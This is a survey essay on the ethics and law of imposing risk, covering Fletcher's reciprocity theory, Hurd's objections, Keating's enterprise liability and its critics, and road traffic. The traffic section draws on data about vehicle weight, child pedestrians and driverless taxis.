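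Compensation works well for mines and docks, where money can make good the loss, but badly for deaths. Lenman's hobbyist could not make his kitchen explosions permissible by promising to pay his neighbours' heirs. For grave risks, then, willingness to pay is not enough, and permissibility must also depend on what the exposed people gain or how large the risk is. Reciprocity can still explain why some risks need less justification than others, because the people exposed to them are free to impose similar risks themselves.

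### Hurd's objections

Heidi Hurd argues that Fletcher's theory is incoherent. She takes his reason for making people pay to be unjust enrichment, a gain that one person makes unfairly at another's expense. The shipowner in *Vincent* gained from the act that damaged the dock, but an airline gains nothing when its plane crashes into a house. Any unfair gain came from flying over people who imposed no similar risk on the airline, and it gains in the same way from every flight that lands safely. She concludes that on Fletcher's theory "persons should be taxed for risks, not sued for harms". She also finds it odd that he allows excuses, since someone who takes another person's umbrella by honest mistake still has to give it back.

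Fletcher does not need the premise about enrichment. He describes compensation as a surrogate for equal security, and a duty to pay for harm already provides security in advance. Suppose a single reservoir has a 1 percent yearly chance of doing $100,000 of damage to a mine. The reservoir's owner could pay the miner $1,000 every year, whether or not there is a flood, or pay $100,000 if there is one. Either way, the miner's expected net loss is zero. Charging the owner for the risk as well as for the flood would compensate the miner twice. This reply fails if the owner goes bankrupt or the flood kills someone, and in those cases Hurd is right that an equal right to security would require something before the harm occurs.

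The puzzle about excuses is harder to solve. If liability works like insurance for the miner, he is uninsured whenever the person who harmed him has an excuse. Fletcher's suggestion of social insurance would cover him in those cases, but taxpayers would then provide the security that the risk-taker took away.

Hurd next argues that if physical laws determine everything that happens on the scale of cars and reservoirs, each event has an objective probability of one or zero. On this view, a bullet that misses someone's head by an inch never had any chance of hitting it. Like Perry, she takes any probability in between to reflect ignorance. Fletcher must therefore choose a point of view from which to compare two people's risks. The defendant and the victim may assess the risks differently, and an all-knowing God would see no risks at all. Hurd doubts that a judgment from some fourth point of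 view could show that the defendant did wrong.

Every theory of risk, including negligence law, faces this difficulty. People have to act on the evidence they have, and a court can ask what was known about reservoirs when the landowner built one. Fletcher also doesn't need to show that the landowner did wrong. He later criticised other theorists for making wrongdoing essential to liability, because that left them unable to explain *Rylands* or *Vincent*. If the danger was undiscoverable, the defendant has the excuse of unavoidable ignorance.

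### Sorting risks into kinds

Fletcher himself raised the most serious problem for his theory, which is how abstractly to describe risks when deciding whether they offset each other. The risks from one person's dog and a neighbour's cat presumably do, but he was less sure about a car and a bicycle, or about a man who plays baseball in the street and a neighbour who hunts quail in the woods. One could group all sports that send objects through the air as posing the same kind of risk, whether the objects are baseballs, arrows or bullets. He concluded that the right level of abstraction was a matter of judgment.

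Hurd thinks the difficulty of deciding which risks are alike should have made Fletcher give up the theory. Suppose one neighbour keeps an ocelot, a wild cat that tends to pounce from high places, and another likes to hang heavy safes over the pavement. Both impose "risks from above", but so do people who keep pigeons or play golf. Hurd sees no principled way to choose a level of description between one so specific that no two risks are alike and one so general that all risks are. Courts could use the categories for which accident statistics exist, but then a victim's rights would depend on which accidents someone happened to count.

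The best reply is to compare all the risks that each person imposes, instead of matching one risk with another. Suppose a pit bull has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of giving the neighbour a bite that costs $10,000. The neighbour has only goldfish, but his pond has a one-in-two-hundred chance each year of flooding the dog owner's cellar and doing $2,000 of damage. Each imposes an expected loss of $10 a year on the other, so their risks are reciprocal even though the harms are different in kind.

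Hurd anticipates this too. She says that comparing "total risk packages", as Fletcher's theory requires, would be an administrative nightmare, because the neighbour may also own a tractor that can roll, a boomerang and a store of poison. That is a good reason not to attempt an exact calculation. But Fletcher asks only whether two people impose *roughly* the same degree of risk, and we can see that a homeowner does not endanger an airline without listing everything the homeowner owns.

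Her deeper objection is that the probabilities themselves depend on how the risk is categorized. The chance of a bite differs among dogs in general, pit bulls, and pit bulls with careful owners. She is right, and comparing packages does not avoid the problem. However, insurers and any judge who weighs costs against benefits face the same problem, so it cannot be a reason to prefer the paradigm of reasonableness.

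Expected loss also has a drawback, because it lets trivial harms offset grave ones. A neighbour whose barbecue smoke does $10 of damage to the laundry every year has not earned the right to impose a $10 risk of death. It seems better to compare deaths with deaths, injuries with injuries and property damage with property damage. This brings back a few kinds of risk, but it sorts them by what the victim could lose, which is what a right to security protects. The ocelot and the safe then belong in the same category, and the pigeons in another, because either of the first two could kill a passer-by.

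### Risks that nobody notices

Hurd's last objection would apply even if risks were easy to compare. Suppose someone walks under a suspended safe without knowing it is there, and the safe does not fall. Her life has gone no worse than if she had taken another street. Such a case is usually called *pure risk*, a term that *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* uses for risks that do not result in the harm they threaten and of which the potential victim is unaware. According to Hurd, freedom from pure risk has no value, so an equal share of it has none either. The person who hung the safe may be culpable, and the criminal law may punish him, but without harm he has not wronged anyone.

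This barely weakens Fletcher's rule about payment, since he makes people pay only once harm has occurred. It matters more for permissibility. If Hurd is right, the man in Smith's Russian roulette case is culpable but has not wronged the sleeper. Many people will find that hard to believe, but even those who accept it can say that he acted impermissibly. Killing the sleeper would have wronged him gravely, and that is reason enough not to risk killing him, whether or not the risk itself harms him.

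### Avoidability and benefits

In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2014) finds no compelling moral rationale for nonreciprocity and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity.

Several cases support him. If a camper ignores the warning signs and pitches his tent beside a quarry on the day of a blast, the quarry imposes a risk on him that he does not return. Yet he could easily have avoided it by sleeping somewhere else, and his claim to compensation looks weak. As for benefits, the Restatement applies strict liability if a zoo animal escapes and injures someone who lives nearby, but not if it injures a visitor. The visitor endangers the zoo no more than the neighbour does, and the difference is that she came to see the animals. Similarly, a surgeon's patient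 poses no danger to the surgeon, but she can normally recover only if the surgeon was negligent.

These cases show that nonreciprocity cannot be the whole basis of liability, though it may still matter. The camper and the visitor both chose to approach the danger, and Fletcher could say that they gave up part of their claim, since he already treats participation as a waiver. Benefits are harder for him to accommodate because he insists that the victim's right does not depend on how useful the risk is. But a theory of fairness can take account of who receives the benefits without simply adding them up.

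### When ordinary people would impose strict liability

If reciprocity matters in ordinary judgments of fairness, as Fletcher's theory predicts, people should be less willing to make a careful person pay for an accident when the victim was imposing the same risk. Sanders, Kugler and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments, reported in the *Wake Forest Law Review* article *Must Torts Be Wrongs?*.

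In the researchers' story, a careful man called Mr Blair runs over a small spike hidden under leaves. His tyre bursts, and he hits a cyclist, whose medical bill is about $15,000. Mr Blair is driving a pickup truck in one version and riding a bicycle in the other. Participants decided whether he should pay all of the bill, part of it or nothing. In one experiment, 198 people read both versions. In a second, 256 adults each read only one, so that they could not tell that the researchers were varying the vehicle. A later experiment with 235 participants used the story again, alongside one about a chemical leak, and told about half of them to imagine that they were jurors and that courts apply a negligence rule.

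| Experiment | Truck hits cyclist | Bicycle hits cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant read both versions | 58% (37%) | 45% (26%) |
| Each participant read one version | 63% (44%) | 42% (24%) |
| Later experiment, private trips, no instructions | 58% (35%) | 46% (26%) |
| Later experiment, private trips, juror instructions | 13% (4%) | 7% (1%) |

*Share of participants who made Mr Blair pay something, with the average share of the bill in brackets. The first two rows combine private and business trips.*

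The difference between truck and bicycle is in the direction Fletcher would expect. It was statistically significant in the first two experiments but not in the later one, where fewer people read each story. However, a truck is more dangerous than a bicycle whoever it hits, so participants may have been reacting to the danger rather than the lack of reciprocity. A story in which one truck hits another would help to separate these explanations, but none of the experiments includes one.

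The bicycle result is more awkward for Fletcher's theory. The risks are fully reciprocal, yet over 40 percent of participants still made Mr Blair pay something. Most of them recognized that he was careful. Of those who assigned any liability in the first two experiments, 74 and 84 percent gave as a reason that he had caused the accident even though he was not negligent. Most who made him pay chose only part of the bill, which suggests that they wanted the two riders to share the loss. Neither of Fletcher's paradigms provides for that, since under each the loss either shifts to the person who caused it or stays with the victim.

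The juror instructions nearly eliminated liability in the bicycle story. They had less effect in the chemical leak story, where an undetectable valve defect caused a railway's tank car to release toxic fumes, which a man in a nearby house breathed in. The instructions reduced the share of participants who made the railway pay at least something from 83 percent to 44 percent. Some participants thought the railway was not entirely innocent, but 30 percent of the "jurors" who thought it was entirely innocent still held it liable.

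## Matching burdens to benefits: Keating and enterprise liability

Fletcher decides who should pay for an accident by comparing the risks that two people impose on each other. The legal scholar Gregory Keating asks instead whether the people who gain from a risky activity also bear its costs. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, observed that American judges often relied on this principle while academic theorists ignored it. In 1968, for example, a federal appeals court held that a business cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents "characteristic of its activities". Keating cites a study by James Henderson, who found that judges in product liability cases appealed to fairness more than to efficiency but had more trouble explaining why fairness supported their decisions. Keating tries to supply that explanation.

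### Security and the liberty to endanger others

Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, argues that people need both security from injury and the liberty to put others at some risk if they are to carry out their plans. Complete protection of either would eliminate the other. Fair terms reconcile the two in a way that even the people they burden could not reasonably reject.

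Keating distinguishes what is reasonable from what is rational. A rational person pursues her own ends intelligently, while a reasonable person is also willing to act on terms that others can accept. A climber may rationally risk her own life to reach the summit of Everest, but she may not risk someone else's just because she thinks the summit is worth it. The dock owner in *Vincent* could rationally have charged the captain a penny less than the loss he faced at sea, but this would have been unreasonable because it treats the shipowner's property as less important than the dock owner's.

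Because people value different things, Keating compares their burdens in terms of what everyone needs, such as security and liberty, rather than how strongly each person wants something. Lenman's hobbyist therefore gains no extra permission to cause explosions even if he wants them more than his neighbours want quiet.

Keating judges whether terms are fair by comparing people's burdens under alternative rules. The choice between negligence and strict liability therefore depends on whether the cost of accidents that happen despite reasonable care would burden victims or injurers more heavily. Unlike Hansson, Keating does not require fair terms to leave everyone better off than before. Giving the vote to an excluded group, for example, makes those who used to rule alone worse off, but they cannot reasonably object.

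### Reciprocity of risk, harm and benefit

Keating thinks that if a practice affects everyone equally, the fair starting point is to divide its burdens and benefits equally. Few practices affect everyone equally, though. For example, lorries that carry petrol through cities can explode, and people in Manhattan, who may drive very little, benefit less from them than people in Los Angeles do. When benefits are unequal, Keating thinks people should presumptively bear burdens in proportion to what they gain.

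An arrangement can therefore be reciprocal in one respect and not in another. Suppose a careful firm blasts rock at the edge of a village, with a 1 percent chance each year of wrecking a house worth $300,000. The villagers do nothing that could damage the firm's property, so the *risk* is not reciprocal.

Now suppose that every villager also owns a quarry and blasts as powerfully as the firm does. They all endanger each other to the same degree, so the risk is reciprocal. But when a rock comes through one woman's roof, she alone loses $300,000, so the *harm* is not reciprocal unless the others share her loss.

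*Benefit* can be reciprocal even if only the firm blasts. The villagers gain from the work without endangering anyone if the firm is cutting a tunnel that will bring them a railway, but they gain nothing if it sells the stone in a distant city. Even with the railway, the woman whose house is wrecked does not gain in proportion to her burden, because she gets the same train service as everyone else.

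Fletcher's rule depends on whether the risk is reciprocal. Keating wants the people who benefit from a risk to share the cost of the harm it causes, which could mean compensating the woman even in the village where everyone blasts.

### The costs of an activity

Enterprise liability is a form of strict liability that charges the cost of an organised activity's characteristic accidents to the activity itself, and spreads that cost among the people who take part and benefit. The blasting firm would pay for the wrecked house and charge slightly more for its stone, so its owners and customers would share the loss. The "enterprise" may also be an industry or a whole society, as in New Zealand's accident compensation scheme.

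Fletcher argued that strict liability for reciprocal risks merely replaces the risk of injury with the risk of having to pay. Keating agrees that this is true when accidents are isolated misfortunes between unrelated people, in what he calls a "world of acts". But he thinks most modern accidents belong to a "world of activities", where harm is predictable. If a company fills enough bottles with fizzy drink, some will explode, and if a coast guard gives enough sailors shore leave, some will come back drunk and destructive.

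The two mill owners with reservoirs show why scale matters. Each had a 1 percent chance every year of doing $100,000 of damage to the other. If there are a thousand such mill owners, about ten reservoirs burst each year. Under negligence liability, careful owners owe nothing, so about ten neighbours each lose $100,000. If strict liability leads all the owners to insure, each pays about $1,000 a year and nobody is ruined.

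However, the mill owners could achieve the same result under negligence liability by insuring their own mills. Keating objects that such insurance spreads losses among potential victims rather than among those who create the risk. This is a good objection in the blasting case, where the villagers would pay premiums to make someone else's stone cheaper. It is weak in the mill case, because the mill owners are both the potential victims and the people who create the risk. His case for strict liability is therefore strongest for nonreciprocal risks, where Fletcher already supported it.

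Another difficulty is deciding which activity an accident belongs to. A blast wrecks a house only because someone blasted and someone else built a house there. Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein conclude that only a judgment of fault can attribute the accident to one activity. Keating replies that courts already use other tests, such as whether a worker was injured in the course of employment. These tests require a judgment about what is characteristic of an activity, but not about who was careless. He has since conceded that they can fail when an accident involves many activities. If a train hits a school bus, the railway, the school, the bus manufacturer and the traffic department may all have contributed, and a court may have to look for fault.

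### Harming without repairing

In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), a cement plant in New York covered its neighbours' land with dust. The company had installed the most effective devices available, so only closing the plant would have stopped the dust. The court let the plant keep running but made the company pay damages.

If the company had refused to pay, it would have committed what Keating calls a conditional wrong, "harming without repairing". The wrong in negligence liability is the way someone acted, while the wrong in strict liability is only the failure to repair the harm.

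Keating's theory goes further than Fletcher's, which left open whether an activity was permissible. For Keating, compensating the people an activity injures is a condition of carrying it on rightfully. A risk can be reasonable, in that the liberty to impose it is worth more than the security lost, and still be unfair to the people exposed to it if nobody compensates them when they are hurt.

### A price for harming

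Several legal scholars have criticised these ideas as Keating develops them in his book *Reasonableness and Risk*. Papayannis (2025), in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice*, objects that Keating treats damaging someone's property too much like eating in a restaurant, where a customer does nothing wrong as long as he pays the bill. Papayannis thinks the blasting firm has a duty not to harm its neighbours, and breaches it by wrecking a house even if it could not have prevented the accident. He also asks why people should have a right not to be harmed by a cyclist, but only a right to compensation from someone who uses explosives.

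Papayannis points out that a good reason to take a risk need not be a good reason to cause harm. In the film *The Deer Hunter*, a prisoner plays Russian roulette because it is his only chance of escape. That gives him a good reason to risk killing himself, but not to kill himself. Likewise, the value of blasting may justify the risk to the house without justifying its destruction.

Keating wrote in 2006 that enterprise liability "exacts a just price from injurers", but he denies that it gives anyone a licence to do as much harm as they can pay for. Under strict liability, a firm must take reasonable care and also pay for the harm it causes, so it may not skip an affordable precaution and set the money aside for damages. He also thinks it is a mistake to describe *Boomer* as imposing a duty never to harm. The judges could have enforced such a duty by closing the plant, but they decided not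 to.

This is a good answer to the charge that firms could buy their way out of taking care. It is less convincing about the harm that remains after they have taken care, because payment for that harm does work much like a price. But Papayannis, like Keating, would let the firm continue blasting and make it pay. They disagree about whether a fully compensated neighbour has been wronged.

Whether someone who permissibly harms another person also wrongs her may depend on what she loses. In *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, Steel (2025) thinks that the shipowner in *Vincent* has no reason to feel guilty once he has paid for the dock. But if someone has to destroy another person's home to save his own life, Steel finds it more natural to say that he permissibly wrongs the homeowner.

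Cappelletti (2024) accepts in *Justifying Harm-Based Strict Liability* that harming without repairing is a moral wrong, but not that it is a legal one. The distinction matters to lawyers, but a theory of permissible risk needs only a moral wrong. Keating (2026) maintains in *Seven Critics* that he can meet most of the objections to his book, including doubts about conditional wrongs.

### Justice between two people

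Fletcher and others had already objected that spreading losses is a matter of distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares out burdens and benefits. They said tort law should do corrective justice, which requires a person to repair the wrong he did to another. Papayannis similarly thinks that Keating's concern with distribution crowds out what the injurer owes the victim.

He argues that Keating's reasoning would also cover carelessness. A hospital that treats enough patients will lose some through mistakes, just as some of a bottler's bottles will explode. If predictability were enough to turn a duty not to harm into a duty to pay, doctors would have no duty to avoid those mistakes. Keating can reply that a doctor could have avoided each mistake by taking reasonable care, whereas the cement company could not have avoided the dust without closing.

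Papayannis also values the power that tort law gives a victim to hold her injurer to account. A compensation fund may pay her faster, but it does not give her that power. For example, Spain and Colombia have funds for victims of terrorism, but nobody thinks these funds settle what the terrorists owe.

Keating answers with a story by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron about two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both take their eyes off the road to look at a shop window. Fortune drives on without incident, but Fate hits a motorcyclist, who is left in a wheelchair for life and sues for $5 million. Papayannis insists that Fate did something quite different from Fortune, because he injured someone. Keating agrees, but says only luck made the difference, as it does between the buyers of winning and losing lottery tickets. He thinks justice between people therefore favours sharing the loss among those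 who took the same risk.

The story supports sharing the cost, but not removing the victim's claim against the person who hurt him. Liability insurance allows the cost to be shared while the victim keeps his claim. The motorcyclist can sue Fate, and Fate's insurer pays with money collected from drivers like Fortune.

### Who benefits, and how much

Cappelletti argues that matching burdens to benefits involves two ideas that can conflict. One is that people must pay for harm they do in pursuit of their own gain, and the other is that people must bear costs in proportion to their gains. Suppose a small contractor earns $50,000 for blasting the railway tunnel, while the passengers save millions of dollars' worth of time. The contractor owes the woman $300,000 for her house under the first idea, but the passengers owe nearly all of it under the second.

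Keating could say that the passengers belong to the enterprise too, and that the contractor should have bought insurance and included the premium in its price. That resolves the conflict when the contractor can predict the danger and negotiate a price that covers it. When it cannot, someone has to decide whether the woman's claim is mainly against the party that wrecked her house or against everyone who rides the train. The proportionality principle does not settle that question, though Keating can let other considerations settle it, because he treats proportionality as a starting point for deliberation.

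It is also unclear whether the injurer must actually benefit. Steel imagines that the shipowner damages the dock in a reasonable attempt to save his cargo, but loses the cargo anyway. He should surely still pay, even though he has gained nothing at the dock owner's expense. Steel suggests that he owes compensation because his interests justified the damage, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

Keating similarly argues that the people who would keep a business's profits if things went well should bear its losses if they go badly. This explains why an unprofitable quarry must still pay for the house, and why an airline must pay for a crash from which it gains nothing, the case that troubled Hurd. But people take nearly all their risks in pursuit of their own ends, as Steel points out, so the principle could make everyone strictly liable for every accident. Keating avoids this result by limiting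 the principle to organised activities with predictable harms, but this limit is based more on the practicalities of insurance than on the idea that those who benefit should pay.

### Social insurance and the limits of payment

Sometimes nearly everyone benefits from a risk that no private firm imposes. A public vaccination programme, for example, may protect a whole population while making a few people seriously ill. Yunmeng Cai argued in 2022 that when institutions impose risks on citizens, justice requires sharing the losses through social insurance. This fits Keating's principle well, because the taxpayers who fund the insurance are also the people who benefit. The insurance would also cover victims whose injurers have an excuse, as Fletcher suggested.

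Social insurance is harder to defend in the case of the firm that sells its stone in a distant city. Taxpayers who gain nothing from the quarry would pay for the houses it wrecks, and Keating thinks they could reasonably object if its owners and customers could pay instead. The firm would also have less reason to blast carefully, unless its contributions rose with the damage it did.

All these remedies require someone who can pay. If a blast does $50 million of damage and the firm has only $5 million, the victims bear nine-tenths of the loss. Insurance helps only if accidents are fairly independent. The thousand mill owners can cover ten floods a year by paying $1,000 each, but a storm that burst every reservoir would do $100 million of damage, a hundred times what they pay in a year. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) therefore separates catastrophes that are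 still insurable from those that are not.

Compensation also requires someone to receive it. If the blast kills a woman, the firm can support her children and give up any profit from the work, but Keating grants that it cannot undo the harm. Taken strictly, his principle implies that the firm has harmed her without repairing the harm, however much it pays. If the firm need only repair what money can repair, the principle protects her children but offers her nothing.

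## Road traffic as the standard case of reciprocal risk

Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, yet almost everyone believes that careful driving is permissible. If they are right, something must justify it before anyone gets hurt, because compensation cannot make up for a death. Defenders of fairness-based theories usually say that drivers accept risks from one another on equal terms.

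Driving is a convenient example because readers know the danger, most of them both create it and face it, and nearly everyone benefits from being able to travel. It is also used to test theories of risk. Bhargava and Berkey (2016) observe in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that most philosophers would reject a theory that forbids driving rather than consider whether driving is sometimes wrong. Hansson drops his rule 2 partly because it would stop all car traffic. His rule 3 lets people drive in exchange for letting others drive, though he writes only that "we may suppose" this exchange benefits everyone.

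The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Drivers endanger one another to about the same degree.
2. Each driver gains more from the general permission to drive than she loses by it.
3. The same rules apply to everyone.
4. So each driver's exposure to the risks of other people's driving is fair.

The conclusion applies only to people who drive, so it covers the pedestrian on the country road only if he drives on other days.

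### Who dies on the road

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). The 21 percent in the title is the fall in the death rate per person since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9 percent, as the road safety charity iRAP points out in *WHO new data*.

More than half of the people killed on the roads in 2021 were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. WHO's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* (2023) reports that motorcyclists made up nearly a third of deaths, pedestrians 23 percent, cyclists 6 percent, and people in cars and other light four-wheeled vehicles 30 percent. These shares do not show who endangered whom, since some motorcyclists die by hitting a tree. But when a collision between a car and a pedestrian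 is fatal, the person killed is nearly always the pedestrian.

The danger also varies greatly between countries. Low- and middle-income countries have about 60 percent of the world's vehicles but 92 percent of its road deaths, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). In 2021 there were 21 road deaths per 100,000 people in low-income countries and 8 in high-income ones, according to *The impact on public health* by PIARC, the World Road Association. According to WHO's latest figures, deaths fell by 36 percent in its European region and rose by 17 percent in its African region.

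This gap is not itself a failure of reciprocity, because a driver in Stockholm does not endanger anyone in Malawi. But low-income countries have only 1 percent of the world's motor vehicles, so most of the people a driver endangers there have no car and cannot impose a similar risk on him. The claim that road users impose similar risks on one another fits a Swedish motorway much better than a highway through a village where hardly anyone owns a car.

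### Heavy vehicles

Even two drivers on the same motorway may not endanger each other equally. In *Pounds that Kill* (2011), the economists Anderson and Auffhammer combined police reports on two-vehicle collisions in eight American states with data on each vehicle's weight. They estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 47 percent. The published version (2014) gives a range of 40 to 50 percent.

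Anderson and Auffhammer found evidence that heavy vehicles are deadlier to the people they hit because of their weight, not because the people who choose them drive more dangerously. If dangerous driving were the cause, collisions between two heavy vehicles should be deadlier than collisions between two light ones, but weight did not predict deaths when the two vehicles weighed the same. They also got similar estimates by comparing vehicles carrying different numbers of people, since passengers add weight whatever the model. They were less sure about the effect of a vehicle's shape. Pickups, SUVs and minivans were about 40 percent deadlier to the people they hit than cars of the same weight, but aggressive drivers may prefer such vehicles.

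In a shorter article (2014) with the same title, they add that the extra weight protects a vehicle's own occupants about as much as it endangers those in the other vehicle. Suppose two cars of equal weight collide, and the chance that someone dies is 2 in 1,000 in each car. If one car had been 1,000 pounds heavier, the chance would be nearly 3 in 1,000 in the lighter car and about 1 in 1,000 in the heavier one. The driver of the heavier car would therefore impose almost three times the risk she bears. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) cites a more pessimistic estimate that each life saved by driving a large vehicle comes with 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others.

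These estimates come from older vehicles. Since 2009, American manufacturers have changed the front ends of SUVs and pickups so that they no longer ride up over a car's bonnet in a crash. *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2025) compares crashes in 2017–22 with crashes in 2011–16, in which some of the SUVs and pickups still had the old front ends. In the earlier period, people in cars were 90 percent more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. In the later period they were 20 percent more likely to die, although pickups were still almost twice as deadly as cars.

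The institute also estimated what an extra 500 pounds does to vehicles on either side of the average weight of 4,000 pounds.

| Vehicle gaining 500 pounds | Deaths among its own drivers | Deaths among drivers of cars it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 pounds | 17 fewer | less than 1 more |
| SUV under 4,000 pounds | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup under 4,000 pounds | less than 1 fewer | 4 more |
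| Car over 4,000 pounds | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV over 4,000 pounds | less than 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 pounds | less than 1 fewer | 7 more |

*Change in driver deaths per million vehicles registered for a year, as estimated by IIHS.*

Extra weight in a small car mostly protects its driver from heavier vehicles, which makes the risks on the road more equal. In a pickup that is already heavy, extra weight protects almost nobody and kills people in other cars. Seven deaths a year per million pickups works out to about a one in 140,000 chance of a death for each pickup each year, or roughly one in 10,000 over fifteen years of ownership.

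The kind of crash also matters. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) reports that a larger striking vehicle is associated with less injury to its own driver in both rear-end and sideswipe crashes. It is associated with more injury to the other driver only in rear-end crashes.

A heavy pickup clearly imposes a nonreciprocal risk on the small cars around it, while two heavy pickups impose a reciprocal risk on each other, though there is no exact weight at which reciprocity ends. Fletcher's theory therefore suggests that the pickup's owner should pay for the additional harm its weight does to people in small cars, even if she drives carefully.

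Liability law does not achieve this. As Anderson and Auffhammer point out, a driver is liable only if she was negligent, and few drivers could afford to pay for a death. When they wrote, the minimum insurance required in 44 American states was $25,000 or less for each person injured. They recommend taxing petrol, or taxing each mile by the vehicle's weight, and estimate that vehicle weight imposes an average total cost on others of $586 per vehicle a year. A tax seems reasonable here, although Hurd thought it an embarrassment for Fletcher's theory that it implied a tax on risks. But the tax would compensate people in small cars only if it led others to buy lighter vehicles or the government spent the revenue on making people in small cars safer.

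### The same rules for everyone

The pickup's owner might reply that although the risks are unequal, everyone is equally permitted to buy a pickup, and that she would not object if her neighbour bought one.

But many people cannot afford a large vehicle. Even if everyone could and bought one for protection, drivers would be no safer from one another. Anderson and Auffhammer, who compare the result to an arms race, found that collisions between two heavy vehicles are no safer on average than collisions between two light ones. Drivers would also spend more on steel and fuel, and pedestrians would be worse off.

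A farmer who drives a pickup to tow a trailer has a better justification than a commuter who only wants to be safer than other people. The farmer would still benefit if everybody else had a pickup, and his neighbours may eat what he grows. The commuter benefits from the permission to drive one only as long as other people do not use it.

Applying the same rules to everyone is therefore not enough to make a practice fair. A rule that let everyone drive at any speed would apply equally to a racing driver and a nervous beginner, but it would suit the racing driver much better.

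### Children and other people who never drive

A child cannot impose nearly as much risk on drivers as they impose on her. She might run into the road and make a driver swerve, but this is rare, and the driver has a seat belt and an airbag. Road injuries are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29, according to WHO.

Large vehicles make the imbalance worse. *Do sports utility vehicles and light truck vehicles cause more severe injuries* (Robinson et al., 2025) reviewed studies of real crashes that compared how badly different vehicles injure pedestrians and cyclists. Those hit by an SUV were 44 percent more likely to die than those hit by an ordinary car. Carey (2025) reports in *Young children 'twice as likely to die if hit by SUV'* that the increase was 82 percent for children and 130 percent for children under ten.

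Most pedestrians are less of a problem for the argument. Someone who walks to the shop on Monday and drives to work on Tuesday both imposes and bears risk, even if she is on foot when a driver hits her. Nine in ten people surveyed call themselves pedestrians, according to WHO, and many of them presumably also drive. But the argument does not cover people who don't drive because they are blind, cannot afford a car or do not want one.

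Almost all the risk between a child and a passing driver falls on the child, although she may drive when she grows up and other people may reciprocate on her behalf. If driving past her is permissible, a better explanation than reciprocity is that she benefits from traffic, since an ambulance can reach her, a bus takes her to school, and lorries bring her food.

That explanation justifies less than the usual argument does. It justifies the risks from ambulances, buses and delivery lorries, but not necessarily those from a pleasure drive past the child's school in a heavy SUV. Pleasure drives in general are plausibly still justified, because nobody could run a road system that checked the purpose of each trip, and the child benefits from the system as a whole. But this does not explain why the system must allow high speeds near schools or vehicles that are unusually dangerous to children,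 since it could restrict both and still deliver her food.

### Gaining from traffic and bearing needless risk

Most drivers probably gain more than they lose. Road crashes killed about 36,600 people in the United States in 2025, according to Stobbe (2026) in *Road deaths have declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries*. That is roughly one person in 9,000, which would add up to a risk of nearly 1 percent over eighty years. Many Americans would accept such a risk to reach their jobs, doctors and relatives.

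This compares driving with no traffic at all, but people could also drive more safely. According to the WHO, a 1 percent rise in average speed increases the risk of a fatal crash by 4 percent, so a 5 percent reduction in speed might prevent nearly a fifth of fatal crashes. On a fast road where everyone endangers everyone else equally, each driver may gain more than she loses and still face a danger that the others could easily reduce.

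Using a phone while driving is a similar case, which Hurd mentions alongside the California speeders. According to the WHO, drivers who use a phone are about four times as likely to crash, so even if everyone did it, each driver would have good reason to want the others to stop.

So the argument needs another premise, that drivers do not impose much more risk than their purposes require. Bhargava and Berkey defend a principle of this kind, on which someone must use a means to her end that imposes significantly less risk of death and injury on others if it is as available, effective and cheap as the riskier one. They think this principle helps explain why drunk driving is wrong, and they would count even a 5 or 10 percent increase in risk as significant when it falls on a large population.

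### Whether acceptance justifies the deaths

Philosophers have written little about whether ordinary driving is permissible. Douglas Husak complained of this neglect in *Vehicles and Crashes* (2004). *Why Not Road Ethics?* (2020) asks why ethicists ignore a subject that involves over a million deaths a year, and uses the case of speeding to argue that ethical analysis is mandatory.

The neglect is a problem for anyone who uses driving to test a theory. If theorists reject every principle that forbids driving, the principles they keep will permit it, but this does not show that driving is permissible. The problem does not defeat Hansson's argument, because rule 2 would also forbid almost all other technology. A principle that forbade only fast driving in towns, or only the heaviest private vehicles, would be much harder to dismiss.

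People's acceptance of road deaths is also weak evidence that the deaths are justified. A man who drives to work on a dangerous road may think the risk is worth taking, or he may have no bus to take instead. He may also have grown up with the danger and never thought about it.

The long-term goal of Vision Zero, a policy that Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997, is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in traffic. The policy rejects the idea that a society may accept some number of road deaths in exchange for mobility. WHO's director-general expressed a similar view in July 2026, saying that all road deaths are preventable and "none are acceptable". In the "safe system" approach that WHO recommends, planners assume that people will always make mistakes and design roads, vehicles and speed limits so that people survive those mistakes.

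The claim that no road death is acceptable is better read as saying that the duty to reduce risk continues even after drivers are exposed to it equally. Taken literally, the claim seems to forbid driving, because for now every year of traffic will bring more deaths, but governments that adopt goals based on it do not close their roads. The continuing duty resembles Hansson's duty of improvement, which remains after an exposure has been justified.

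There is good evidence that past levels of risk were higher than necessary. Ten countries, including Denmark, Japan and Norway, more than halved their road deaths between 2010 and 2021 without giving up cars. If Danish drivers were exposed to each other's risks about equally in 2010, then by the argument from reciprocity, there was nothing wrong with that year's death toll, even though it was more than twice as high as in 2021.

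### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi may be empty between fares. If it hits another car, the people in that car may die, while the company that operates the taxi loses at most a vehicle and some money. The company's managers may use the same streets, but the taxis expose them to no more risk than anyone else there. The risk is therefore nonreciprocal, and Fletcher's theory would make the company pay for the harm even if neither the engineering nor the driving was careless.

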